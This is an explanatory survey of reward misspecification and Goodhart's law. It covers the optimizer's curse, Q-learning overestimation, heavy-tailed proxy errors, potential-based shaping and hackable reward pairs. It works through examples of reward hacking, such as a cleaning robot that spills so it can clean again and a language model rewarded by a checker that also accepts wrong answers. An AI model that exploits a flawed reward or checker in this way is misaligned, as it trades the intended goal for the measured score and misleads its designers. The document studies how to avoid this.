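A designer usually learns the average error from the data, but the bounds depend on the largest error. Suppose there are 1,000 state-action pairs, all equally frequent in the data, with true rewards between 0 and 1 and a mean absolute error of 0.01. The absolute errors then add up to 10, and all of that error could be on a single pair with a proxy reward of 10 and a true reward of 0. The policy that collected the data spends a thousandth of its time on that pair, so the proxy overstates its average reward by only 0.01. A policy that can move to the pair and stay there gets a proxy reward of nearly 10 per step and a true reward of nearly 0. A designer who checked 500 steps drawn at random from the data would have a 61% chance of missing the bad pair.

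A proxy reward of 10 would look suspicious on a scale that ends at 1, and the designer could cap it. But the same average error could also come from ten pairs with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. If the best policy earns 0.9 per step under both the true reward and the proxy, the planner will still stay on one of those ten pairs, losing a true return of about 90 at γ = 0.99.

A commenter on *Bounding Goodhart's Law* makes the general objection that a low average error over the plans people might think up is a more realistic assumption than a low maximum error, but that a maximiser may well choose one of the few plans where the error is huge. The designer needs a low average error over the states that the final policy visits. Van Roy, in *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration* (2005), shows that weighting errors this way gives better guarantees for a simple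 kind of value approximation that assigns one number to each group of states. But nobody knows which states the final policy will visit until the planner has used the approximation to choose that policy.

### The optimizer's curse

A planner can also go wrong when no single error is large. If it compares several noisy estimates and picks the highest, it tends to pick one that is too high, even if each estimate is correct on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem in business decisions, where an executive picks the project with the best forecast and is then disappointed by the result.

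In their simplest example, three options are all worth 0 and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the executive expects 0.85 and gets 0. With 30 options the average disappointment is about 2. The problem shrinks when the options really do differ, because noise is then less likely to decide the winner. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give these figures for three evenly spaced options:

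| Gap between neighbouring options | Chance of picking the best | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

Because of a simulation error, the original article reported too low a disappointment for a gap of 1 (0.22), so the curse fades more slowly than the article suggested.

Disappointment is different from regret. When all three options are worth the same, disappointment is at its highest but regret is zero, because no other option was better. With a gap of 1, the executive picks a worse option 27% of the time and loses at least 1 each time, so the average regret is at least 0.27. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates these two quantities for randomised experiments and shows that the best correction depends on which one the decision-maker cares about.

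Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior belief about how good such options usually are. If true values are normally distributed around 0 with variance τ², and estimates have error variance σ², Bayes' rule multiplies each estimate by τ²/(τ² + σ²). When all the estimates are equally reliable, this lowers the forecasts without changing their ranking, so it removes the disappointment but doesn't reduce the regret. It can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on the online explanation *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagines one box of coins with a reliable label of 50 and nine with very unreliable labels, the highest of which is 60. All nine hold 45 coins, so the box labelled 50 is the better choice. Other commenters object that the remedy depends on having a good prior, and it isn't obvious where a decision-maker should get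 one. This objection is serious when nobody can write down the reward function.

### Repeated maximisation in Q-learning

An executive maximises once. A planner that uses the Bellman equation maximises at every update, and each result feeds into the next. The best-studied case is Q-learning, an algorithm that learns action values from experience and does not need a model of the transitions. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, it moves its estimate towards a target:

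Q(s,a) ← r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, asked what happens if the stored values are noisy, as they will be when a neural network has to generalise from limited experience. Suppose the m actions in s′ are equally good and each estimate has an independent error, uniform between −e and e. The largest of m independent draws from the interval 0 to 1 averages m/(m+1). Stretching the interval to run from −e to e gives

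expected overestimate = e(m−1)/(m+1)

For m = 5 and e = 1 this is about 0.67. The update multiplies it by γ, so at γ = 0.9 one backup makes the target 0.6 too high on average. If the states that follow are similar and each backup has fresh noise, the next target is too high by 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.14. The bias b eventually settles at 6, the solution to b = 0.6 + 0.9b. At γ = 0.99 it would settle at 66, even though the noise never exceeds 1.

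The bias does harm because its size depends on how many similar actions a state offers. If every value were too high by the same amount, the policy would not change. Suppose one door leads to a room with five equally useless actions, which earn 0 forever, and another leads to a corridor with a single action, which earns 0.4 per step forever. At γ = 0.9, the corridor door is worth 0.9 × 0.4 / (1 − 0.9) = 3.6, and the maximum adds no bias there because the corridor has only one action. The room door is worth 0, but Q-learning estimates its value at about 6, so the agent will usually choose the room.

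Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be largest in navigation, where many movements lead to places of about equal merit, and smaller in games, where few moves are good. They also worked out how accurate the approximation must be when the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. The values have to rise along the route for the agent to follow it, but discounting makes the differences between neighbouring values very small when the goal is far away. With 5 actions and a route of 60 steps, they expected learning to fail if e is above about 0.009. This figure assumes a worst case, in which the overestimate is as large as the formula above allows and every later value on the route is already correct. In their experiments with a simulated robot that had to get round an obstacle, learning failed completely at γ = 0.98, even with the approximation method that otherwise worked best. One of the less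 successful neural networks often learned values that were too high by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1.

Maximising over estimates can lead to overestimation even when the errors aren't random. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) considered m equally good actions whose errors sum to zero and have a mean square of C. They proved that the highest estimate must be too high by at least √(C/(m−1)). With two actions, the errors have to be +x and −x, and the maximum picks the estimate that is too high by x. They also found that a Q-learning agent with a deep network overestimated its values, sometimes enormously, in Atari games that involve no randomness. In two games with extreme overestimation, the agent's score dropped when the overestimation began.

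### Double Q-learning

The maximum in the Q-learning update chooses an action and also supplies its value, so a lucky error counts twice. van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning* (2010), separates the two jobs. The algorithm keeps two tables, Q_A and Q_B, and each new experience updates only one of them, chosen at random. To update Q_A, it finds the action a* that looks best in the next state according to Q_A, then looks up the value of that action in the other table:

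Q_A(s,a) ← r + γ Q_B(s′,a*)

The update for Q_B swaps the roles of the two tables. Since Q_B learned from different experiences, an action that Q_A overrates by chance is no more likely than any other to have a high value in Q_B.

van Hasselt's demonstration was roulette, with 170 possible bets of one dollar and the option to walk away. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average. At γ = 0.95, after 100,000 rounds in which it updated every action, ordinary Q-learning with one common learning rate valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. Double Q-learning came close to the right values much sooner.

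Double Q-learning does not remove every error. If Q_A sometimes picks the wrong action, Q_B gives that action's lower value, so the estimate is too low. With two actions worth 1 and 0, and a 20% chance of picking the wrong one, the average estimate is 0.8 instead of 1. Van Hasselt calls the method "not a full solution". The version for deep networks uses a delayed copy of the network in place of a second one. The two share most of their training history, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the result as only a partial mitigation.

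More experience also reduces the overestimate in ordinary Q-learning, but slowly. *ADDQ* (2025) studies a small problem with k equivalent noisy actions, in which the algorithm averages over all its visits. After n episodes, the overestimate is at least of order σ√(k log k)/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, so halving this lower bound takes four times as many episodes.

Statisticians call the same idea cross-fitting. They choose the option that looks best in one part of the data and estimate its value with the rest. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, cross-fitting did best when the options were similar, and the uncorrected estimate did best when they differed widely.

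All of this assumes that the two sets of estimates err independently. Double Q-learning can't correct an error in the proxy reward, because it updates both tables with the same reward. If the proxy gives a reward of 1 for spilling, both sets of estimates will include that reward.

### When the proxy is the true value plus an error

With errors of that kind, choosing the option with the highest proxy score may or may not improve the true value. In a simple model, each option is drawn from a population and has a proxy score M = G + ξ, where G is its true value and ξ is the error. In a sequential problem, the options are policies, G is the true return, and ξ is the sum of the reward errors weighted by the policy's occupancy of each state-action pair. Suppose the reward errors are independent, with mean zero and the same standard deviation. The standard deviation of ξ is then a tenth as large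 for a policy that divides its time evenly among 100 state-action pairs as for a policy that stays on one pair. Very high proxy scores are therefore more likely to come from policies that repeat the same few actions in the same few states.

If G and ξ are independent and normal, a high proxy score is good news. The expected true value of an option with score m, measured from the average, is

m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

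If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in proxy score is real. With both variances at 1, the top 10% of options by proxy score have an average true value of 1.24, the top 1% of 1.88 and the top 0.1% of 2.38. The optimizer's curse is present at every level of selection, since the average true value is only half the average proxy score, but stricter selection never lowers the average true value.

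The result depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly its probability falls as it gets larger. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved this by comparing several distributions. Their argument is easiest to see with just two options, one worth 1 and one worth 0. To reach a proxy score of m, the good option needs an error of m − 1 and the bad one needs an error of m. The table gives how many times likelier the good option is to reach m, for a normal error with standard deviation 1, an exponential error with mean 1, and a power-law error whose chance of exceeding x falls as x^−2.5:

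| Proxy score required | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 11 | 40,000 | 2.7 | 1.27 |
| 101 | more than 10⁴³ | 2.7 | 1.03 |

As the requirement gets stricter, the good option's advantage grows if the error is normal, stays the same if it is exponential, and disappears if it follows a power law. Under a power law, an error of at least 101 is almost as likely as one of at least 100, so being worth 1 hardly helps an option meet the requirement.

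El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied exponential and power-law errors with true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. With an exponential error, the expected true value rises to a plateau, after which further selection is useless. They call this weak Goodhart. With a power-law error, the expected true value rises, then falls back towards 0.5, the average for an option chosen at random. During the fall, the proxy and the true value are negatively correlated among the top options, so the lower-scoring of two top options tends to be the better one. They call this strong Goodhart.

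*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives general conditions under which the expected true value of the selected options returns to the population average as the required proxy score, t, grows. The true value and the error must be independent, and the true value must have a finite mean. The error must be subexponential, which roughly means that when two errors have an enormous sum, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it. The tail of the true value must be lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t. The paper also finds that a KL penalty does not solve the problem.

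These results describe the limit, but a real optimiser stops before reaching it. *Whether or Where?* (2026) tested best-of-n selection with up to 512 samples, at six levels of correlation between proxy and true value. The errors followed Student's t distributions, whose tails get thinner as a parameter increases. With that parameter set to 2.5, 3, 4 or 6, the true value rose and then fell at all six correlations, though the fall came later and was smaller when the correlation was higher. At 30, the true value kept rising over the whole range, although that distribution also has a power-law tail and would eventually cause a fall.

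Designers often judge a proxy by its correlation with the true value, so it helps to know how much selection a given correlation allows. For true values between 0 and 1 and a power-law error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule that the share of options selected should be no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation. This is about half the options for ρ = 0.9 and about 14% for ρ = 0.99. Selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is much too strict for other distributions. In their example where both the true value and the error followed power laws and the error had the heavier tail, selection became harmful only at around one option in four million. When the true value had the heavier tail, the proxy stayed excellent at every level of selection.

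### Errors that depend on the true value

If the error is independent of the true value and heavy-tailed, the worst outcome in the limit is to have gained nothing. Selection can do active harm when the two are related. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended the normal case to allow a covariance c between them. The share of the proxy score that is real becomes

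(Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ) + 2c)

They assume that G varies more than ξ, which keeps this slope positive. Without that assumption, it can be negative. For example, with Var(G) = 1, Var(ξ) = 4 and covariance c = −1.5, the slope is −0.25, so true value falls by a quarter of a point on average for each extra point on the proxy, even though both distributions have thin tails. A designer could notice this, because the proxy is negatively correlated with the true value from the start.

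When a proxy's error has heavy tails, the problem can stay hidden until selection is strong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an example in which the error has mean zero and the same variance for every true value, but a thicker tail when the true value is worse. Ordinary statistics would not reveal a problem with the proxy. Yet as selection gets stricter, the expected true value of the selected options falls without limit, because the highest scores come from the options with the thickest tails, which are the worst ones. Thinner tails don't always help. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi where large errors coincide with low true values, the true value fell to its minimum faster when the error's tail was thinner.

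Such a dependence can arise when an algorithm changes its users. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever they have already seen. The proxy was the user's estimated satisfaction over 100 rounds, and it was wrong only in underestimating how quickly the user's taste shifts. Across 100,000 randomly drawn algorithms, the proxy's correlation with the true score was 0.8. The algorithm with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the best available algorithm had a true score of 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple model is not compelling evidence about real systems.

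Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, base a policy argument on these theorems. Developers of general-purpose AI can't write down the true objective, so they can't measure the tail of the error or tell in advance where further optimisation will start to do harm. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a firm limit on optimisation, such as stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin. They also argue that strong Goodhart is a plausible default, because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves out.

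The first argument is stronger than the second. An unmeasured tail could be thick or thin, and having many ways to go wrong doesn't show that the errors follow a power law. The true value might also have a heavy tail, in which case the proxy could remain useful. In the random decision problems of Karwowski and colleagues, the true return peaked and then fell in only about a fifth of the experiments. A developer who can measure the true value of some highly selected options can check whether it is still rising, but this won't reveal a fall that begins only under stronger selection than the developer has tested.

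## Can a proxy be good enough never to mislead?

The bounds in the previous section limit how much a planner can lose by maximising a flawed proxy. A designer might hope for a proxy that never rises while the true return falls, so that it would not matter how hard the agent optimises or where it stops. Such proxies exist, but if the agent can randomise its actions, the only useful ones rank policies exactly as the true reward does.

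### Changes that leave the ranking alone

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by it, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A less obvious harmless change comes from reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide an agent while it learns. But when Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal and didn't punish it for riding away, it rode in circles around its starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), gives a simplified version in which each step earns −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and each step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1 in total, so without discounting, going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal.

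The repair comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this bonus to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step back now loses an extra 3. A step forward earns 2 and a step back earns −4, so the pair totals −2, the same as with no bonus.

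The general proof is a telescoping sum. Over a run of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The starting potential doesn't depend on the policy. The other term vanishes as T grows, provided γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount.

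Suppose an agent in a two-step task with γ = 0.9 starts at a potential of 2, passes through a state with a potential of 5, and finishes. The first bonus is 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 and the second is 0 − 5 = −5, for a discounted total of 2.5 − 4.5 = −2. If the agent goes through a state with a potential of −10 instead, the bonuses are −11 and +10, and the total is still −11 + 9 = −2. The total is the negative of the starting potential only if the final state has a potential of zero, a condition that *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes explicit. If the agent could choose between an ending with a potential of 0 and one with a potential of 5, the second would earn it an extra 0.81 × 5 = 4.05.

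The cleaning robot shows the difference between an ordinary bonus and a potential-based one. Suppose its designer knows the true reward, which is 1 for each step of rest in the clean room, and adds a bonus for cleaning to speed up learning. At γ = 0.9, starting from the dirty room, the returns are:

| Policy | True return | With a bonus of 1 | With a bonus of 3 | With a potential-based bonus of 3 |
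|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait forever | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean once, then rest | 9 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Clean and spill forever | 0 | 5.26 | 15.79 | 0 |

A bonus of 3 for cleaning makes the robot spill. The potential-based version gives the dirty room a potential of 0 and the clean room 3/0.9 ≈ 3.33. Cleaning still adds 3 to the reward, but spilling now subtracts 3.33 and each step of resting subtracts 0.33. Many designers would think to penalize spilling but not resting.

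*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that potential-based bonuses can still be positive at every step of a loop. If every state has a potential of −10 and the discount factor is 0.9, each step earns a bonus of −9 + 10 = 1 forever. The discounted bonuses add up to 10 under every policy, though, so looping gains nothing. This example also shows that adding a constant to every reward is harmless in a task that never ends. In a task that can end, a positive constant rewards the agent for putting off the ending.

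Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If the designer can assume nothing about the environment, positive scaling and potential-based bonuses are the only changes to the reward that are sure to preserve the best policy. A designer who knows the transition function can also safely move reward between the possible outcomes of an action, as long as the average stays the same. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that two reward functions rank all policies alike if and only if they differ by some combination of these three changes.

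All three start from the true reward, so they don't help a designer who can't write it down. That designer needs a proxy whose ranking of policies may differ from the true reward's but never reverses the order of any two.

### Hackable pairs

Skalse and colleagues turned this requirement into a definition. Two reward functions form a hackable pair, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

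J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If the set contains no such reversal, the pair is unhackable. A tie under one of the rewards doesn't count as a reversal, so an unhackable proxy can ignore some distinctions that the true reward makes, or add new ones. Two kinds of proxy are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. An equivalent proxy ranks all policies as the true reward does, and a trivial one gives them all the same return, so it can't help choose between them.

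Their main example is a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean: attic, bedroom and kitchen. The true reward is 1 per room, or [1,1,1]. If the designer leaves out the kitchen, the proxy is [1,1,0]. A plan that scores higher than another on this proxy cleans at least one more of the two listed rooms. The other plan can gain at most 1 by cleaning the kitchen, so it can tie on true reward but never come out ahead. This proxy is therefore unhackable. The proxy [1,0,0] is hackable, because it scores cleaning only the attic above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the true reward is 1 for the first plan and 2 for the second.

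Ignoring differences in value can also be safe or unsafe, depending on what the values are. If the rooms are really worth [1, 1.5, 2], a proxy that values them equally causes no reversal. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone. Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule for which details a designer can leave out, short of comparing every pair of plans.

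The safe case depends on the robot never randomising. A robot that cleans the attic with probability one half and otherwise does nothing has an expected return of 0.5 under both the true reward [1,1,1] and the proxy [1,1,0]. A robot that always cleans the kitchen has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 0, so the two rewards rank these robots in opposite order.

### Why randomising rules out almost every proxy

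The half-chance trick works in any environment where the agent can flip a coin at the start and commit to one of two policies. Suppose a true reward and a proxy are unhackable and neither is trivial. Then some policy is best under both, and some policy is worst under both. Varying the coin's bias between these two gives a range of mixtures from worst to best under either reward. Any other policy has the same true return as one mixture and the same proxy return as one mixture. If those two mixtures differ, a coin with a bias between theirs beats the policy under one reward and loses to it under the other, which unhackability rules out. The two mixtures must therefore be the same for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies alike.

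Most algorithms use agents that choose at random again at every step, rather than flipping a coin once and committing to the result. In a hallway, an agent that picks left or right once will reach an end, while one that picks again at every step wanders. Skalse and colleagues needed a geometric proof for agents that choose again at every step, and the cleaning room can illustrate it.

Let x be the robot's discounted count of cleaning and y its discounted count of resting, both unscaled. The counts for waiting and spilling follow from these two, so each policy corresponds to a point (x, y). The reachable points fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0) for waiting forever, (1, 9) for cleaning once and then resting, and (5.26, 0) for cleaning and spilling forever. True return is y. With a cleaning bonus of b, proxy return is y + bx. Lines of equal true return are horizontal, and lines of equal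 proxy return slope downwards. From any point inside the triangle, a small move to the right and slightly down, between the two lines through that point, raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. The two lines coincide only when b = 0.

The general proof has the same structure. It assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that all states are reachable, and that rewards depend only on the current state and action.

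A set of policies is open if the action probabilities of any policy in it can shift slightly in any direction without the policy leaving the set. Policies in an open set give every action positive probability, so they visit every state. Dividing the occupancy of a state and action by the total occupancy of the state then gives the action's probability, so different policies have different occupancies. By a standard theorem of topology, the occupancies of an open set of policies can also shift slightly, without leaving their own set, in any direction that the constraints on occupancies allow.

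A policy's return is linear in its occupancy, so each non-trivial reward has flat surfaces of equal return. If the surfaces of two rewards cross, some small change in occupancy raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. If they don't cross, the returns increase either in the same direction, which gives the same ranking of policies, or in opposite directions, which reverses the ranking. Because of linearity, two rewards that agree on the ranking in one small region agree on all policies.

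Hence, on any set of policies that contains an open set, an unhackable proxy is either trivial or equivalent to the true reward. This still applies if we consider only good policies or only nearly deterministic ones. For any ε > 0, the policies whose return is within ε of the best contain an open set. So do the policies that give one action in each state a probability of at least, for example, 0.99.

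*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the same result differently. Return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so it changes smoothly with the policy. If some small change in policy raises one return and lowers the other, there is a reversal. If no change does so anywhere in the open set, the rankings must agree. This proof doesn't require return to be linear in the misspecified component, so it also covers errors in the transition model.

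### When the agent has finitely many policies

The theorem does not cover an agent that must choose from a finite list of policies, such as those that never randomise. The cleaning robot has three distinct policies of this kind, shown in the table above. With a bonus of 1, waiting, resting and spilling have proxy returns of 0, 10 and 5.26, and true returns of 0, 9 and 0. The proxy ranks spilling above waiting, although their true returns are equal, but it does not reverse any true ranking. Spilling overtakes resting under the proxy only when the bonus exceeds about 2.11.

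Skalse and colleagues proved that for a finite set of policies, there is generally a proxy that never misleads. They gradually change any reward function into its negative, which must eventually reverse the ranking of some pair of policies. A pair must tie before its ranking reverses, so the reward function at the first tie has reversed no rankings, but it still ranks the policies differently from the original. The path must avoid trivial rewards, or the first tie might be between all the policies at once.

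The original theorem required only two policies with different occupancies, which isn't enough. In May 2026, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* added the missing condition that the policies' occupancies must not all lie on one line. If they do, a single number determines how a reward function compares every pair of policies. A proxy is equivalent to the true reward if its number has the right sign, reverses every pair if it has the wrong sign, and ties them all if it is zero. The occupancies of two policies always lie on a line, so the original theorem fails in the smallest case it covered. The correction is minor because the occupancies of larger sets of policies rarely all lie on one line.

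### Simplification

Designers often think of a proxy as the true reward with some detail removed. Skalse and colleagues call a reward function a simplification of another if it turns at least one strict preference into a tie, keeps every existing tie and reverses no preference. This condition is stricter than unhackability. The cleaning bonus of 1 is unhackable on the robot's three policies but does not simplify the true reward, because it breaks the tie between waiting and spilling.

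The robot's true reward has no useful simplification on that list. Waiting and spilling must stay tied, so a simplification could only drop the distinction between them and resting, which would leave everything tied. In the three-room example, the designer might want the attic not to matter as long as the other two rooms are clean. But returns add up room by room, so the attic's reward would have to be zero, and the robot would then ignore the attic even when the other rooms are dirty.

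For any finite set of policies, let D be the number of independent directions in which their occupancies differ, and let D′ be the number found by comparing only policies with equal true return. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when D′ is at most D − 2. Policies that tie under the true reward must also tie under the simpler one, so too many independent ties rule out any non-trivial simplification. For the cleaning robot, D is 2 and D′ is 1, so it has no non-trivial simplification. The theorem as printed counts D one too high, so it wrongly implies that a simplification exists for any two policies with different returns.

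Even when the true reward has no ties between policies, the designer can't freely choose which distinctions to drop. Skalse and colleagues studied an environment with two states, where each action moves the agent to the state of its choice, γ is 0.5 and the starting state is random. Of the 24 ways to order the four deterministic policies without ties, only 12 are possible under any reward function. One of these, from worst to best, is always going to state 0, staying put, always going to state 1, and always switching. A reward function can tie the bottom two policies and keep the rest in order, but none can do the same with the middle two. If the middle two tied, the return of always going to state 0 would be halfway between their return and that of always switching, so always going to state 0 would no longer be worst.

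### Hackable does not mean hacked

The definition counts a reversal of any size between any two policies, including policies that no training process would produce. With a cleaning bonus of 0.01, the robot's proxy is hackable. But the bonus adds at most 0.01 × 5.26 to any policy's return, so a reversal can lower the true return by at most about 0.053, compared with the best policy's return of 9. A planner that maximized this proxy exactly would still clean once and rest.

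With a bonus of 1, an exact planner also behaves correctly, but some reversals are large. A lazy robot has a 5% chance of cleaning at each step and rests once the room is clean. Its true return is 3.10 and its proxy return is 3.45. The robot that cleans and spills forever has a true return of 0 and a proxy return of 5.26. Training that moved from the first policy to the second would look like progress by the proxy. Skalse and colleagues chose a strict definition partly because real training often stops short of the optimum, and nobody can predict which policies it will pass through.

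Among policies close to the proxy's optimum, reversals still exist but are smaller. With the same bonus of 1, every policy whose proxy return is within 0.1 of the best has a true return of at least 8.81, and no reversal among these policies lowers the true return by more than 0.1. Restricting the robot to near-optimal policies thus makes the proxy nearly harmless, though still hackable.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. Their main objection is that it treats the two rewards symmetrically. A policy with low proxy return and high true return counts as one of the two policies in a reversal, although an agent that maximises the proxy is unlikely to find it. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change along the way. Simple policies of this kind are more worrying, because an agent may learn one early, which leads the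 designer to trust the proxy, and then lose true return as training continues. They suggest ignoring reversals below some size, or weighting each by how likely training is to encounter it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also describes such all-or-nothing definitions as restrictive, and suggests that a more graded measure could be based on correlation, which Laidlaw and colleagues use.

For one kind of training, there is an exact condition for a reversal to occur in practice. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, consider a language model that earns a reward of 1 whenever an automatic checker accepts its answer. The checker accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. Let p be the share of answers it accepts and q the share of those that are wrong. The proxy return is then p and the true return is p(1 − q). In an idealised version of training that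 follows the gradient smoothly, the model passes through a reversal if and only if, at some moment,

p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

The left side is the rate at which accepted answers shift from correct to wrong, and the right side is the rate at which rising acceptance adds correct ones. Suppose the checker accepts 50% of answers at first and 20% of those are wrong, so 40% of all answers are correct. If acceptance rises to 60% and the wrong share to 30%, then 42% are correct. The model's true return goes up, even though wrong answers that pass rise from 10% to 18% of all answers. If the wrong share rises to 40% instead, only 36% are correct, and the two stages of training form a reversal. The designer can't check the condition from the checker's verdicts alone, because q can't be calculated from them.

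The experiments of Pan and colleagues are consistent with this. None of their nine proxies was just a rescaled or shaped version of the true reward, so all nine would be hackable if the theorem extends to their simulators, some of which have continuous states. As the networks grew, the true reward fell in only five of the nine.

### What the advice rests on

Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must either prevent hacking by limiting the set of policies or the amount of optimisation, or use methods that don't maximise a reward, such as imitating human behaviour. Their theorems support this advice less directly than it may seem.

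The case for limiting the policies rests on the result for finite sets, which guarantees that some unhackable proxy exists but not that the designer's own proxy is one. The proof constructs the unhackable proxy from the true reward. Longer lists of policies leave fewer safe proxies, because each new pair with different true returns adds a comparison that the proxy must not reverse. An environment with only 10 states and 4 actions has about a million deterministic policies. Neural networks usually output adjustable probabilities, so in practice their policies are closer to an open set than to a short list.

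If a proxy is hackable and non-trivial, any policy that gives every action some probability can be changed slightly in a way that raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, so even a very small step could do harm. The theorems don't measure the amount of optimisation, and the evidence that a limited amount helps comes from experiments such as those of Gao and colleagues, where the true return rose before it fell.

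Skalse and colleagues also argue that a reward for a narrow task will invariably be hackable with respect to a person's broader values, and that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The theorem does imply that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, since they will almost never rank every policy correctly. Concluding that they can't be safely optimized also requires some estimate of how large the reversals are and whether training will reach them. Skalse and colleagues themselves caution against drawing strong conclusions from such a strict definition. They recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating the policy before deploying it, which makes sense even if most reversals turn out to be small.

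## Why does the true return often rise and then fall?

Nearly every useful proxy ranks some pairs of policies wrongly, but this doesn't explain why the damage tends to come late. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, optimising against a flawed reward model improved a language model's answers before making them worse. Karwowski and colleagues attribute this pattern to the limits on what any policy can achieve. An agent that starts out acting at random has plenty of room to improve, and the change that raises the proxy fastest usually raises the true return too. Once the agent has used up that room, it can raise the proxy only by doing less of one thing to do more of another, which may lower the true return.

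### Two paths across a triangle

The cleaning robot's achievable occupancies fill a triangle. In larger problems, the achievable occupancies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, which has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions for |S| states and |A| actions. On each face, the agent never takes a particular action in a particular state.

We can draw the triangle on a page with the correct distances between its corners and with true return increasing straight upwards. At γ = 0.9, with a dirty room at the start and unscaled counts, waiting forever is the bottom left corner at (0, 0), cleaning and spilling forever is the bottom right corner at (12.3, 0), and cleaning once and then resting is the top corner at (8.6, 10.4). A robot that picks its actions at random has a true return of 2.25 and is inside the triangle at (8.0, 2.6).

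Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus a bonus for each act of cleaning. This proxy is also a direction on the page, tilted to the right of vertical by 53.5° for a bonus of 1.5 and by 78.5° for a bonus of 2.5. Karwowski and colleagues consider steepest ascent, which always moves the occupancy in the direction that raises proxy return most per unit of distance. Under either bonus, the robot's occupancy first moves up and to the right, so its true return rises.

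Both paths then reach the right-hand side of the triangle, where the robot always cleans a dirty room. It can't clean any more by waiting less, so its only remaining choice is whether to rest or spill when the room is clean. Each path turns and follows the side, upwards with a bonus of 1.5 and downwards with 2.5.

| | Bonus of 1.5 | Bonus of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between proxy and true reward | 53.5° | 78.5° |
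| True return at the start | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| True return on reaching the side | 3.96 | 2.80 |
| True return at the end | 9 | 0 |
| Proxy return at the same three points | 6.38, 9.04, 10.50 | 9.13, 12.64, 13.16 |

The proxy return rises all the way in both cases, so a designer who watched only the proxy couldn't tell them apart.

Which way the path turns depends on the side's normal, the direction that points straight out of the triangle at right angles to the side. Here the normal is 70.6° from vertical. A proxy that tilts less than this slides up the side, and one that tilts more slides down. The bonus that tilts the proxy by exactly 70.6° is 2.11, the value at which spilling overtakes resting as the proxy's favourite policy. With more than two dimensions, we can find the direction of the slide by removing from the proxy the part that points along the face's normal. The true return falls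 along the face when

cos θ < cos u × cos v

where θ is the angle between the two rewards, u is the angle between the true reward and the normal, and v is the angle between the proxy and the normal. For the bonus of 2.5, the left side is 0.20 and the right side is 0.33. For the bonus of 1.5, they are 0.60 and 0.32.

The risk that the true return will fall grows along the path. Karwowski and colleagues prove that under steepest ascent the proxy gain per unit of movement never increases. With the bonus of 2.5, this gain is 1.10 inside the triangle and 0.15 along the side. When the gain is that small, the path runs almost at right angles to the proxy, so the true return can fall even if the true reward is close to the proxy. A polytope with many dimensions also has many faces, and the path may turn at each one it meets, so the true return can fall along one face and recover along the next.

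### The projected angle

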